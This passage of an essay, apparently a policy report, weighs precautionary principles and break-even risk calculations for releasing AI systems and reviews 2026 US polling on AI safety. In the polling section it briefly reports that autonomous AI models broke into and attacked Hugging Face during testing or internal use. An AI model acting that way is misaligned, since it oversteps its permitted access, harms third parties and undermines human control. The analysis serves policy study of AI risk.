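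His argument is sound against a rule that any kind of harm can trigger. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he notes that the strong version is not confined to serious or irreversible damage. A rule limited to mass deaths can avoid his objection. If the virus model's main benefit is quicker office work, delaying it means slower office work, and nobody has described a credible path from there to mass deaths. The rule would then count against release but not against delay. Narrowing the rule doesn't help with the vaccine model, because either releasing or delaying it could lead to mass deaths.

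### Three replies

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists paralysis among the standard criticisms of precautionary principles, along with vagueness and hostility to science, and philosophers have proposed many versions in response. Steel adds a requirement of consistency, which means that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. A drafter can check this by applying the rule to the precaution itself. If the rule is triggered by a scientifically plausible path to mass deaths, the drafter asks whether holding the model back also creates such a path.

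The rule can recommend delaying the office model because the delay wouldn't itself violate the rule. Delaying the vaccine model might, and then the drafter has to require stronger evidence or choose another remedy. For Steel, proportionality requires both consistency and efficiency. Efficiency means choosing, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the one with the fewest drawbacks. If a filter on virus questions protects the public as well as a ban would, the developer should use the filter.

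Steel's test removes the contradiction, but it cannot always produce a decision. When the evidence for harm is about equally good for both options, any condition that rules out one also rules out the other. A drafter could also adjust the conditions until the rule gives the answer they wanted, so it is safer to set them before anyone knows which model they will apply to.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, accepts maximin, the worst-case rule from the lake example, only under three conditions he takes from John Rawls. The decision makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that policy isn't based on fanciful disasters.

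The virus model fits quite well if the developer can block the dangerous answers and still provide the office work. Customers then lose little through caution, while an unfiltered release might cause mass deaths. The vaccine model fits badly because the possible gains are enormous and caution also has an unacceptable worst case.

Gardiner's condition about gains also helps show where people disagree about superintelligence. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the statement, calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" and thinks controllable tools can deliver AI's benefits. If he is right, the world gives up little by waiting, and maximin is a reasonable rule. The case for maximin is much weaker if only a superintelligence could provide certain cures, because waiting would mean going without them. Bengio also signed, yet he says that AI able to surpass most people at most cognitive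 tasks could lead to solutions to major global problems. A prohibition would also have a terrible worst case if it left a reckless rival free to build the system.

Sunstein himself came to defend precaution against catastrophe. In *Laws of Fear*, he argued that maximin is particularly important for extremely bad outcomes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) then proposed precautions against the worst case whenever a catastrophic outcome is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe, politicians may delay without good reason because they would bear the burdens of precaution now while the benefits come much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities.

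*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends paying for an "option" to prevent harm later when that harm is irreversible and poorly understood. A developer keeps a similar option by running a model only on its own servers. It loses the users who want to download the weights, but it can still withdraw the model if new evidence suggests greater risk.

Sunstein's catastrophe version needs limits too, because a catastrophe is "possible" in some sense with almost any powerful technology. His later *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI, is about decisions where nobody knows the probabilities. It warns against eliminating the worst case if doing so would impose high costs and risks, create new uncertain risks, or give up large benefits or possible "miracles". Supporters of advanced AI expect such benefits, so a regulator who adopts the catastrophe version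 still has to judge how credible those benefits are.

### Which standards survive

Requiring developers to be certain that an AI model will be beneficial before they release it is unworkable. Researchers could not reach that certainty for an AI mathematics tutor, let alone for a model with thousands of uses. A weaker requirement is reasonable for particular uses. For example, a school that plans to make every pupil use a tutor should have good evidence that it helps, because the pupils can't easily refuse.

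Requiring proof of harm before restricting a product is adequate when mistakes are small and reversible and mainly affect people who chose to use it. An interviewee in The Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two* proposes making More's principle the general rule for innovation, with precaution as a "side constraint" that its supporters must justify in each case. But when the risk is an epidemic, the developer should carry the burden of proof, because it holds the evidence and gains by not looking for more, and the first conclusive proof of harm could be the epidemic itself.

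Proof of safety is unworkable if developers must show that a general model will never cause harm. It can work if they only have to show that a few named catastrophes are very unlikely, but it is then a strict form of proof of tolerable risk. The Statement on Superintelligence could set a workable standard in a similar way, because scientists can reach a broad consensus without being certain. Its supporters would still have to say how much remaining risk that consensus could allow.

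Proof of tolerable risk is the only one of the four that can work for everything from tutors to viruses, because the limit can be loose when the harm is a poor exam mark and very tight when it is mass deaths. But whether it works depends on who sets the limit, since a company that chose its own after seeing its test results could meet the standard with almost any model.

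## Weighing the risk of release against the cost of waiting

Anyone who asks developers to prove that a risk is tolerable needs a figure to compare it with. One option is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the expected harm equals the estimated benefit of release. A second calculation shows how long it is worth waiting for a system to become safer. Both calculations are short, and nearly all the disagreement is about the inputs.

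### The break-even risk

Suppose the future is worth 1 if nobody ever releases a certain AI system. If release goes well, it raises that value by a share g, to 1 + g. With probability p, release ends in a catastrophe that leaves nothing. The expected value of release is then (1 − p)(1 + g). Release beats never releasing when this is more than 1, which is the same as

p < g/(1 + g).

If release would make the future 25% better, g is 0.25 and the break-even risk is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. If it would make the future 1% better, the break-even risk is about 1%. For small gains, the break-even risk roughly equals the gain. These inputs, like the others in this part of the section, are illustrative.

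A 20% risk of losing everything would be a bad limit, because at that break-even point releasing the system is worth no more than not releasing it. At a risk of 19%, the expected value is 0.81 × 1.25, or about 1.01, so society would be accepting almost a one-in-five chance of ruin for an average gain of about 1%. A sensible limit would be well below the break-even risk, above which release makes no sense even to someone who doesn't mind gambling.

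Most releases could not destroy everything. If the catastrophe would destroy only a share h of the future's value, the break-even risk becomes g/(g + h). If the virus model whose main benefit is quicker office work would make the future 0.01% better, and an outbreak would destroy 1% of the future's value, the break-even risk is again about 1%. A product with modest benefits can therefore face a strict risk limit even when the worst case is far short of extinction.

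### How long to wait

Never releasing is rarely the only alternative to releasing now. The developer could wait d years while it improves the safeguards, which cuts the risk from p0 to p1. Waiting costs a share c of the future's value per year. It beats immediate release when

(1 − p1)(1 − cd) > 1 − p0.

If the risk is 5% now and 2% after the wait, waiting is better as long as 1 − cd is more than 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. This means the wait can reduce the future's value by up to about 3.1% and still be worthwhile. At a loss of 0.5% per year, the longest worthwhile wait is about six years.

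| Risk now | Risk after waiting | Cost of each year's delay | Longest wait that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.5% | About six years |
| 5% | 2% | 2% | About a year and a half |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.5% | About five weeks |

When the risks are small, the longest justified wait is roughly the reduction in risk divided by the yearly cost of waiting. In the last row, waiting halves the risk but lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points, which justifies a wait of at most five weeks. Deciding how long to wait therefore requires knowing the size of the risk, not only that a developer promises to halve it.

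These are upper limits, and the best wait may be much shorter. If the risk falls from 5% to 2.2% in the first year and then to 2% over the next five, the developer should release after one year, because the reduction in risk from each later year is too small to justify the delay. The system must also pass the first test when the wait is over. If its benefits would make the future only 1% better, a remaining risk of 2% is still above the break-even point, and the developer should not release it at all.

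The yearly loss from waiting depends partly on the discount rate, which is how much less people value a benefit for each year they have to wait for it. If release would make the future 25% better, the gain is a fifth of the total value. At a discount rate of 2.5%, postponing that fifth by a year loses 0.5% of the total value. The loss is larger if people whom the system would have saved die during the wait.

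### When waiting brings information

The calculation above treats the fall in risk as known in advance. Often the developer doesn't know whether the system is dangerous, and the main reason to wait is to find out. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the value of such a wait, using the choice of whether to develop a piece of wild land. Someone who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development permanently destroys the wilderness. The value of keeping that choice open while learning more is called option value, or quasi-option value. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

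A hypothetical developer is deciding whether to publish a model's weights. It believes there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless, in which case publishing now is worth 100 units, and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing does 500 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is 90 − 50 = 40 units, compared with zero for never publishing, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours publishing.

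Now suppose a year of testing would show whether the model is harmless, but the delay would reduce the benefit by 10 units. The developer would then publish only if the model proved harmless, which is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 on average. The option to wait is therefore worth 81 − 40 = 41.

If the tests would reveal nothing, the developer would face the same gamble a year later, but it would be worth 81 − 50 = 31, so waiting would have lost the developer 9 units. Fisher (1997) likewise argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponement has value only because the decision maker learns something by waiting. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since every figure here is a plain average.

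The answer also depends on whether the release can be reversed. If the developer ran the model on its own servers and could withdraw a dangerous model after losing only 50 units, releasing now would be worth 90 − 5 = 85. This is better than waiting a year for the tests, and it supports offering hosted access first and releasing the weights later.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a treatment arrives. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of climate policy. Money spent on cutting emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that builds up while governments wait for better science is also irreversible. Option value may also be small compared with the ordinary costs and benefits. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that properly valuing the forests' known benefits mattered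 considerably more.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock apply this thinking to AI policy and argue that if transformative AI is possible, governments have an overwhelmingly strong case for keeping their options open. For a single release, the value of waiting depends on what the developer does with the time. A six-month delay could change the decision if the developer uses it to pay for the trial with novices, but probably won't if everyone just waits for new evidence to appear.

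### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

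A planner in this model keeps using the AI until the lives at risk are worth more than the extra growth. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, the planner should stop once a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption. The value of life rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need another dollar less. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast the benefit of additional consumption shrinks as people consume more.

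With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing, however rich people already are. In this case, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner doesn't use the AI at either curvature.

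The difference is so large because a curvature of 2 puts a ceiling on wellbeing. If a year at today's American standard of living is worth 6 units, the ceiling is 7 on Jones's figures, so even infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better. Putting one-sixth into the break-even formula gives a limit of one in seven, or about 14%.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk that everyone faces when AI is adopted. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting, depending on what AI delivers. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

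| What AI delivers | Curvature close to 1 | Curvature of 2 | Curvature of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and 200-year lives | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

For infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the limit is 7.1%, half the 14% from the simple formula, because ordinary growth would eventually provide part of the gain anyway. Longer lives raise the limits so much because the ceiling applies only to how good each year can be, so people can still gain by living more years. Someone who expects AI to make people richer should therefore accept far less risk than someone who expects it to double people's lifespans, unless they think the benefit of more wealth has no ceiling.

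Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it. He notes that it may be best to delay until safety research can't reduce the risk any further, and only then apply his limits. His planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower every figure in the table.

*The AI Dilemma: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to Jones's model. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code for calculating the best pauses had an error and had returned the best of nearby options instead of the best overall. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile in some cases.

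### Slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. They assume a 20% chance that a disaster will occur, after 20 years on average if it does. The disaster does damage worth between one and five times a sector's output, and half the sectors then using the new technology cannot switch back.

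In this model, people learn from the absence of disaster. After 20 years without one, the probability that a disaster is coming has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The planner lets the least dangerous sectors switch to the new technology first and lets the others follow as confidence grows. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

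If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so the last and most dangerous sectors must wait for stronger evidence. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable relative to the next few years, so a short delay matters less. But by Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors switch earlier, after about nine years instead of 18. If the damage in a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth speeds up adoption.

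The most doubtful assumption is that people learn equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt it for simplicity and argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That may be true of AI help with creating viruses, but it is less plausible for AI tutors, whose effects depend on how pupils use them. If evidence comes only from use, people learn nothing while an economy waits 18 years to start adopting the technology, and a few early experiments would be better.

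Their proposal for regulation would still apply after that change. They suggest a sandbox in which sectors where the technology could do little damage can use it freely while the most dangerous sectors wait. They also warn that unregulated firms will adopt it too quickly, because each firm counts only the damage it would suffer itself. The wrong sectors may also adopt it first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy.

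### The timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues for a much shorter wait. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die within decades. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

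If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true when the risk p is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, that threshold falls to 33%.

Bostrom then lets the launch wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these results, before any discounting of the future:

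| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |

The waits are short because, with 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5% of people die in each year of delay. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the first year of waiting lowers it by about two percentage points. That roughly equals the share of people who would die during the year but whom a successful launch would have saved. The planner therefore launches after eight months, with a risk of about 19% that everyone dies.

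The results can be very sensitive to other assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the basic model favours launching at once. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. If people also value each extra year of life a little less than the one before, it becomes 4.4 years. These differences come from value judgements, since the risk and the rate of progress stay the same.

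In a more realistic version, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, because researchers can study the system itself. Bostrom assumes that progress is very rapid for a few months, then fairly rapid for about a year. He concludes that the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

He also adds safety tests, so the planner releases sooner when tests go well and later when they go badly, instead of on a fixed date, as the theory of option value suggests. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, but the risk rises slightly.

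Bostrom's high limits depend on superintelligence being the only route to much longer lives. If other medical progress sharply reduced deaths, fewer people would die during a pause. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause then lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is. His argument also concerns a system that could end ageing, so it doesn't support rushing the release of a model that does office work.

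Much of the gap between Bostrom's months of delay and Acemoglu and Lensman's decades comes from how much people lose by waiting in each model. In Acemoglu and Lensman's, waiting slightly slows economic growth, while in Bostrom's, everyone who dies during the wait loses a chance at more than a thousand years of life.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe, and for most AI systems nobody has a reliable one. The break-even method can still help, because it requires only a judgement about whether the risk is above or below the break-even level. If the break-even risk is 20% and every credible estimate is below 1%, the exact figure doesn't matter. If the break-even risk is 1% and credible estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, as they easily could given how widely experts differ, the method can't show which choice is better. Even a twofold difference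 in risk can change the decision, as in Jones's first model, where doubling the yearly risk was enough to rule out using the AI at all.

The decision to wait is sometimes easier, since it depends mainly on how much waiting would reduce the risk. Two people might put the present risk at 3% and 10% but agree that a particular safeguard would reduce it by two percentage points. If each year of delay does as much harm as adding half a percentage point of risk, both should accept a delay of up to about four years to install the safeguard. They need to estimate only the safeguard's effect, which a developer can partly test even though it can't test the total risk.

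The benefits are just as uncertain as the risks. A developer that wants to launch can assume that its system will cure ageing, and an opponent can assume that it will only speed up paperwork. The calculation is most useful for exposing such assumptions. Someone who defends a 10% risk of extinction has to believe that release would make the future at least 11% better, and others can reasonably ask them why.

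### Whose gains and losses count

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and describes this as one perspective among several. Counting future generations makes waiting much less harmful by comparison. If humanity could last for many thousands of years, postponing a benefit by a year loses a tiny share of the total, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose each year of delay loses only 0.1% of the future's expected value, mostly because other disasters might happen in the meantime. Cutting the risk from 5% to 2% would then justify a wait of about 30 years.

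Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the risk worth accepting. When Jones does this, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the limit rises to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives. That higher limit applies only if the alternative is giving up the technology forever. If people could have the same benefits after 30 years of safety research, giving weight to future generations is a reason to wait.

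Averages also hide who gains and who loses among people alive today. An early release may be an 85-year-old's only chance of a longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer one. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer earlier dates, and that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay. Jones likewise finds that people with little consumption have more reason to gamble than the rich. Bostrom rejects the opposing view that the young deserve priority because someone who has lived to 70 has already had a full life. One of his reasons is a study of hospital patients over 80, which found that more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

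We can't conclude from this that the poor or the old would choose the gamble. They would also need to receive the benefits, and the models are built on the assumption that everyone does. If only rich patients could afford a cure, poor people would bear the risk and get little of the benefit.

A company's break-even risk is higher than society's because the company keeps much of the profit from an early release but can't lose more than it owns, even if the damage to others is far greater. One remedy is to make it pay for the harm. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability after harm works better than restrictions in advance in many scenarios, although the best approach depends on how large the harm could be compared with the benefits. Liability can't eliminate the difference in break-even risk when a catastrophe would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue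 it.

### A rival who does not wait

The delay calculation assumes that nobody else releases a similar system while the developer waits. When several companies have similar capabilities, this is often false. A company could give up months of revenue and protect nobody if a competitor launches an equally dangerous model the following week.

A rival that is no more careless than the developer makes waiting less useful to society but not harmful, because if the rival releases first, society faces the same risk it would have faced anyway. The objection is more serious when the rival is more dangerous. Suppose a two-year wait would cut the developer's risk from 5% to 2%, and each year of waiting would be as bad for society as an added 0.5% risk. Suppose also that a rival might release a system with a 10% risk during that time, and that releasing now would prevent this. Waiting is then better for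 society only if the chance of the rival's release is below about 29%.

A developer that cites a reckless rival as a reason to release has to explain how its own release would stop the rival or protect people from the rival's system. In that example, if the rival will release regardless, going first adds a 5% risk to the 10% that people already face. Early release could help if the developer's model finds and repairs the weaknesses that the rival's would exploit, but the developer can often get that benefit by giving defenders private access.

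A company can also delay a release without falling behind in research. It loses revenue and customers, but it can keep developing the next system, though internal use may carry risks. The objection that rivals will pull ahead is therefore stronger against stopping development than against delaying release.

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company, which could use part of its lead to take extra precautions. The pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he thinks any lead is now only a few months, which would be enough for the five-week wait in the earlier example but not for the waits of a year and a half or six years.

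Longer waits need cooperation or law, and both can fail. A national moratorium may push work into other countries or into military programmes that the law exempts. Parties to an international agreement may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. If computing hardware keeps improving during a pause, progress afterwards may be more sudden and more dangerous. Bostrom also worries that a temporary halt could become permanent or require oppressive control to enforce.

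He suggests a more limited agreement for a close race between the United States and China. Both sides would pause large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors might check that the biggest data centres were idle. The pause would work only if each government trusted the inspections enough to accept the risk of losing the race.

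## What the public wants before AI is released

Supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence want "strong public buy-in" before anyone builds superintelligence. How much risk is tolerable also depends partly on how the people exposed to it value the possible gains and losses. Pollsters have asked the public about AI many times, mostly in the United States. Their questions measure four different attitudes, although at first sight the answers show overwhelming support for precaution.

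| What the question measures | Example | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | Whether the person wants anyone to hold a system back |
| Preferred pace | Is AI developing too fast? | Which systems to delay, and for how long |
| Preferred burden of proof | Should companies have to show that a system is safe before they release it? | How much evidence is enough, and what counts as safe |
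| Accepted probability of harm | What chance of a catastrophe would you accept in return for the benefits? | Whether others should have to accept the same chance |

These attitudes don't always go together. Someone who fears extinction may still want American companies to hurry, because they expect a foreign system to be more dangerous. People with few worries about AI can also think that any company should test its products before selling them. Nearly all published polls measure worry, preferred pace or views on the burden of proof, but a regulator setting a limit would also need to know what probability of harm people accept.

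### How worried people are

For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, soon after a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not.

Other pollsters have found much less worry. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 American citizens between 31 March and 2 April and asked how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". 45% were very or somewhat concerned. Two months later The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters and found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

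Much of the difference probably comes from the wording. People are more readily concerned that AI could threaten survival than that it will end the human race, and they can be concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely. YouGov also offered a "not sure" option, which 18% chose, while hardly anyone was undecided in Quinnipiac's results. Some of the difference may be a real change in opinion, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, between the two polls. Concern about the end of the human race was already growing before then, from 37% in YouGov's March 2025 poll.

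None of these percentages shows how much risk people would accept. Someone who is very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction might still accept it for the sake of new medicines, while someone else might refuse a far smaller chance.

Whether people fear misuse or AI acting on its own also matters for a rule about release. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. Limits on release can keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it, but they do less to stop an autonomous agent, which could cause harm during testing or internal use, as the models that attacked Hugging Face did. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry about models acting on their own to harm people, although they are optimistic about AI's contribution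 to science.

### How fast they want it to go

Answers to questions about pace are more consistent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults surveyed thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It recruited them from a randomly sampled panel, which generally represents the public better than a panel of volunteers.

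Seven months earlier, in February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 19% were content with the pace and 16% were unsure. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* asked registered voters about the use of AI instead of its development. About six in ten said it was moving too quickly and 6% too slowly. These polls agree, which suggests that the preference is fairly stable and that neither the Hugging Face attack nor the September warnings changed it much.

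But people who say "too fast" may not be thinking of catastrophes. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll. His main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A developer that delayed its virus model for a year of safety tests would not address that concern. About eight in ten respondents wanted the government to treat human control of AI as a high priority, and about as many wanted it to protect workers.

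When pollsters offer a choice between slowing down and stopping, more people choose slowing down. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which of four options came closest to their views, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Even Quinnipiac's stricter option requires only that a safety evaluation be possible, not that the systems pass it.

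Some pollsters have mentioned a possible drawback of slowing down, which is falling behind countries such as China. In a Fox News poll of registered voters that Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten preferred careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of such countries. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety before innovation, but 69% also agreed that staying ahead of China was important. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) points out that these answers don't show how people would rank safety and staying ahead of China.

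In the AP-NORC results, about 80% of respondents considered human control extremely or very important for AI policy, compared with slightly fewer than half for competition with China. This ranking is rough because respondents did not choose directly between the two, and people who expect a Chinese lead to threaten human control would not see them as separate aims.

### Who should have to show what

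*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the poll that deals most directly with the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute, which has a strong position on the issue, published the poll in October 2025, the same month as its statement. The research firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points.

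Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which roughly means superintelligence. The description mentioned scientific discoveries and systems that could outmanoeuvre human organisations. It added that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or weeks. It also called the technology controversial, with supporters seeing enormous benefits and critics seeing extreme risks. Respondents then rated lists of possible benefits and risks.

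Overall, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and the other 34% would allow it once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. For expert-level AI, which would match skilled human experts across many tasks, 17% said never and 40% said only after such proof.

The institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), says that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That 5% wanted companies to develop the technology as quickly as possible. The full results also include people who would leave development to normal business processes, which could equally well describe the status quo. On superhuman AI, the two groups together made up 16% of respondents, still a small minority but about three times the share given in the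 summary.

The long introduction probably influenced the answers, though it is hard to tell in which direction. Respondents who had never thought about superhuman AI read about its possible benefits as well as its risks. 66% rated abundance a good reason to develop it, and the same share rated possible human extinction a good reason not to. Since respondents rated each item separately, the results don't show how much risk of extinction they would accept for a given level of abundance.

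Pollsters with no campaign to support have also found that large majorities want outside checks. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Gallup found that 97% of Americans agree that AI safety should be subject to rules, and 72% want independent experts to test systems before release. Americans disagree more about who should write the rules. When people could pick both, about 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together. Only 16% would let each company write its own.

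Independent tests and standards are compatible with several of the burdens of proof discussed earlier. A standard could require a developer to show that the remaining risk is below a limit, or only to run certain tests and publish the results. The word "safe" can also mean different things. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, about three-quarters of respondents supported regulating AI like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before deployment. Many people who ask for proof of safety may therefore want proof that the risk is tolerable, which is what drug regulators require.

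Most Americans don't seem to require certainty that AI will be beneficial, or to reject it whatever its benefits. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its potential benefits, and about 36% agreed that those benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI.

### How the alternatives change the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that favours regulating advanced AI, tested the effect of wording within a single poll. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 through online panels of volunteers, with a reported margin of error of 4.2 points. Most of the policy questions offered a choice between two approaches, each paired with its strongest objection. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) includes these results:

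| Question | Preferred answer | Other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | Formal review, 68% | Light touch, 20% |
| Required or voluntary government review? | Required, 65% | Voluntary, 22% |
| Government-led or company-led standards? | Government-led, 62% | Company-led, 24% |
| Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release? | Support, 71% | Oppose, 13% |
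| Support or oppose national-security testing by the federal government? | Support, 59% | Oppose, 23% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation? | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban? | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |

Support for oversight varies with the wording, but 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats backed even the least popular proposal, national-security testing. Support for that proposal may have been lowest because some people who want tests don't want security agencies to run them. In comparison, 72% of each party supported mandatory testing before release.

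Support for a ban depends much more on the alternative. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 42% chose the ban only when standards weren't an option. The poll found a smaller shift on local data centres, where support for a ban fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included safeguards.

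The institute labels the AI option an "outright ban" in its charts, but respondents who compared it with no regulation read about a temporary ban. It would have barred systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it required a form of proof of safety. Mandatory standards, with safeguards against bioweapons and loss of human control, are closer to requiring proof of tolerable risk. Respondents chose standards, the milder requirement, over a ban by three to one, which is probably the best available evidence on which of these burdens of proof Americans prefer.

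This evidence has weaknesses. Respondents may have taken the standards as a guarantee that nobody would make a bioweapon with AI, and so seen no point in the ban. The option of no regulation may also have attracted few people partly because, as the institute describes it, it left users with all responsibility for illegal activity. Supporters of that option would more likely have stressed existing law, new medicines or competition with China. But a think tank that favours regulation had little to gain from exaggerating public opposition to strict rules, except perhaps to make its own position look moderate.

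The institute also asked people to agree or disagree with single statements, which produced its highest figures. For example, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when they see no alternative, so these figures are weaker evidence of public opinion than the forced choices. They are still consistent with the low support for a ban, because someone could want companies to keep improving today's models under strict rules but stop before the models surpass humans.

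Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey also tended to approve of several things at once. They could support as many approaches as they liked, and the three most popular were heavy regulation, rules like those for pharmaceuticals, and regulation "like software". Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. The survey probably included few people who work in AI, but their answers are a reason not to treat support for a single proposal as a considered choice.

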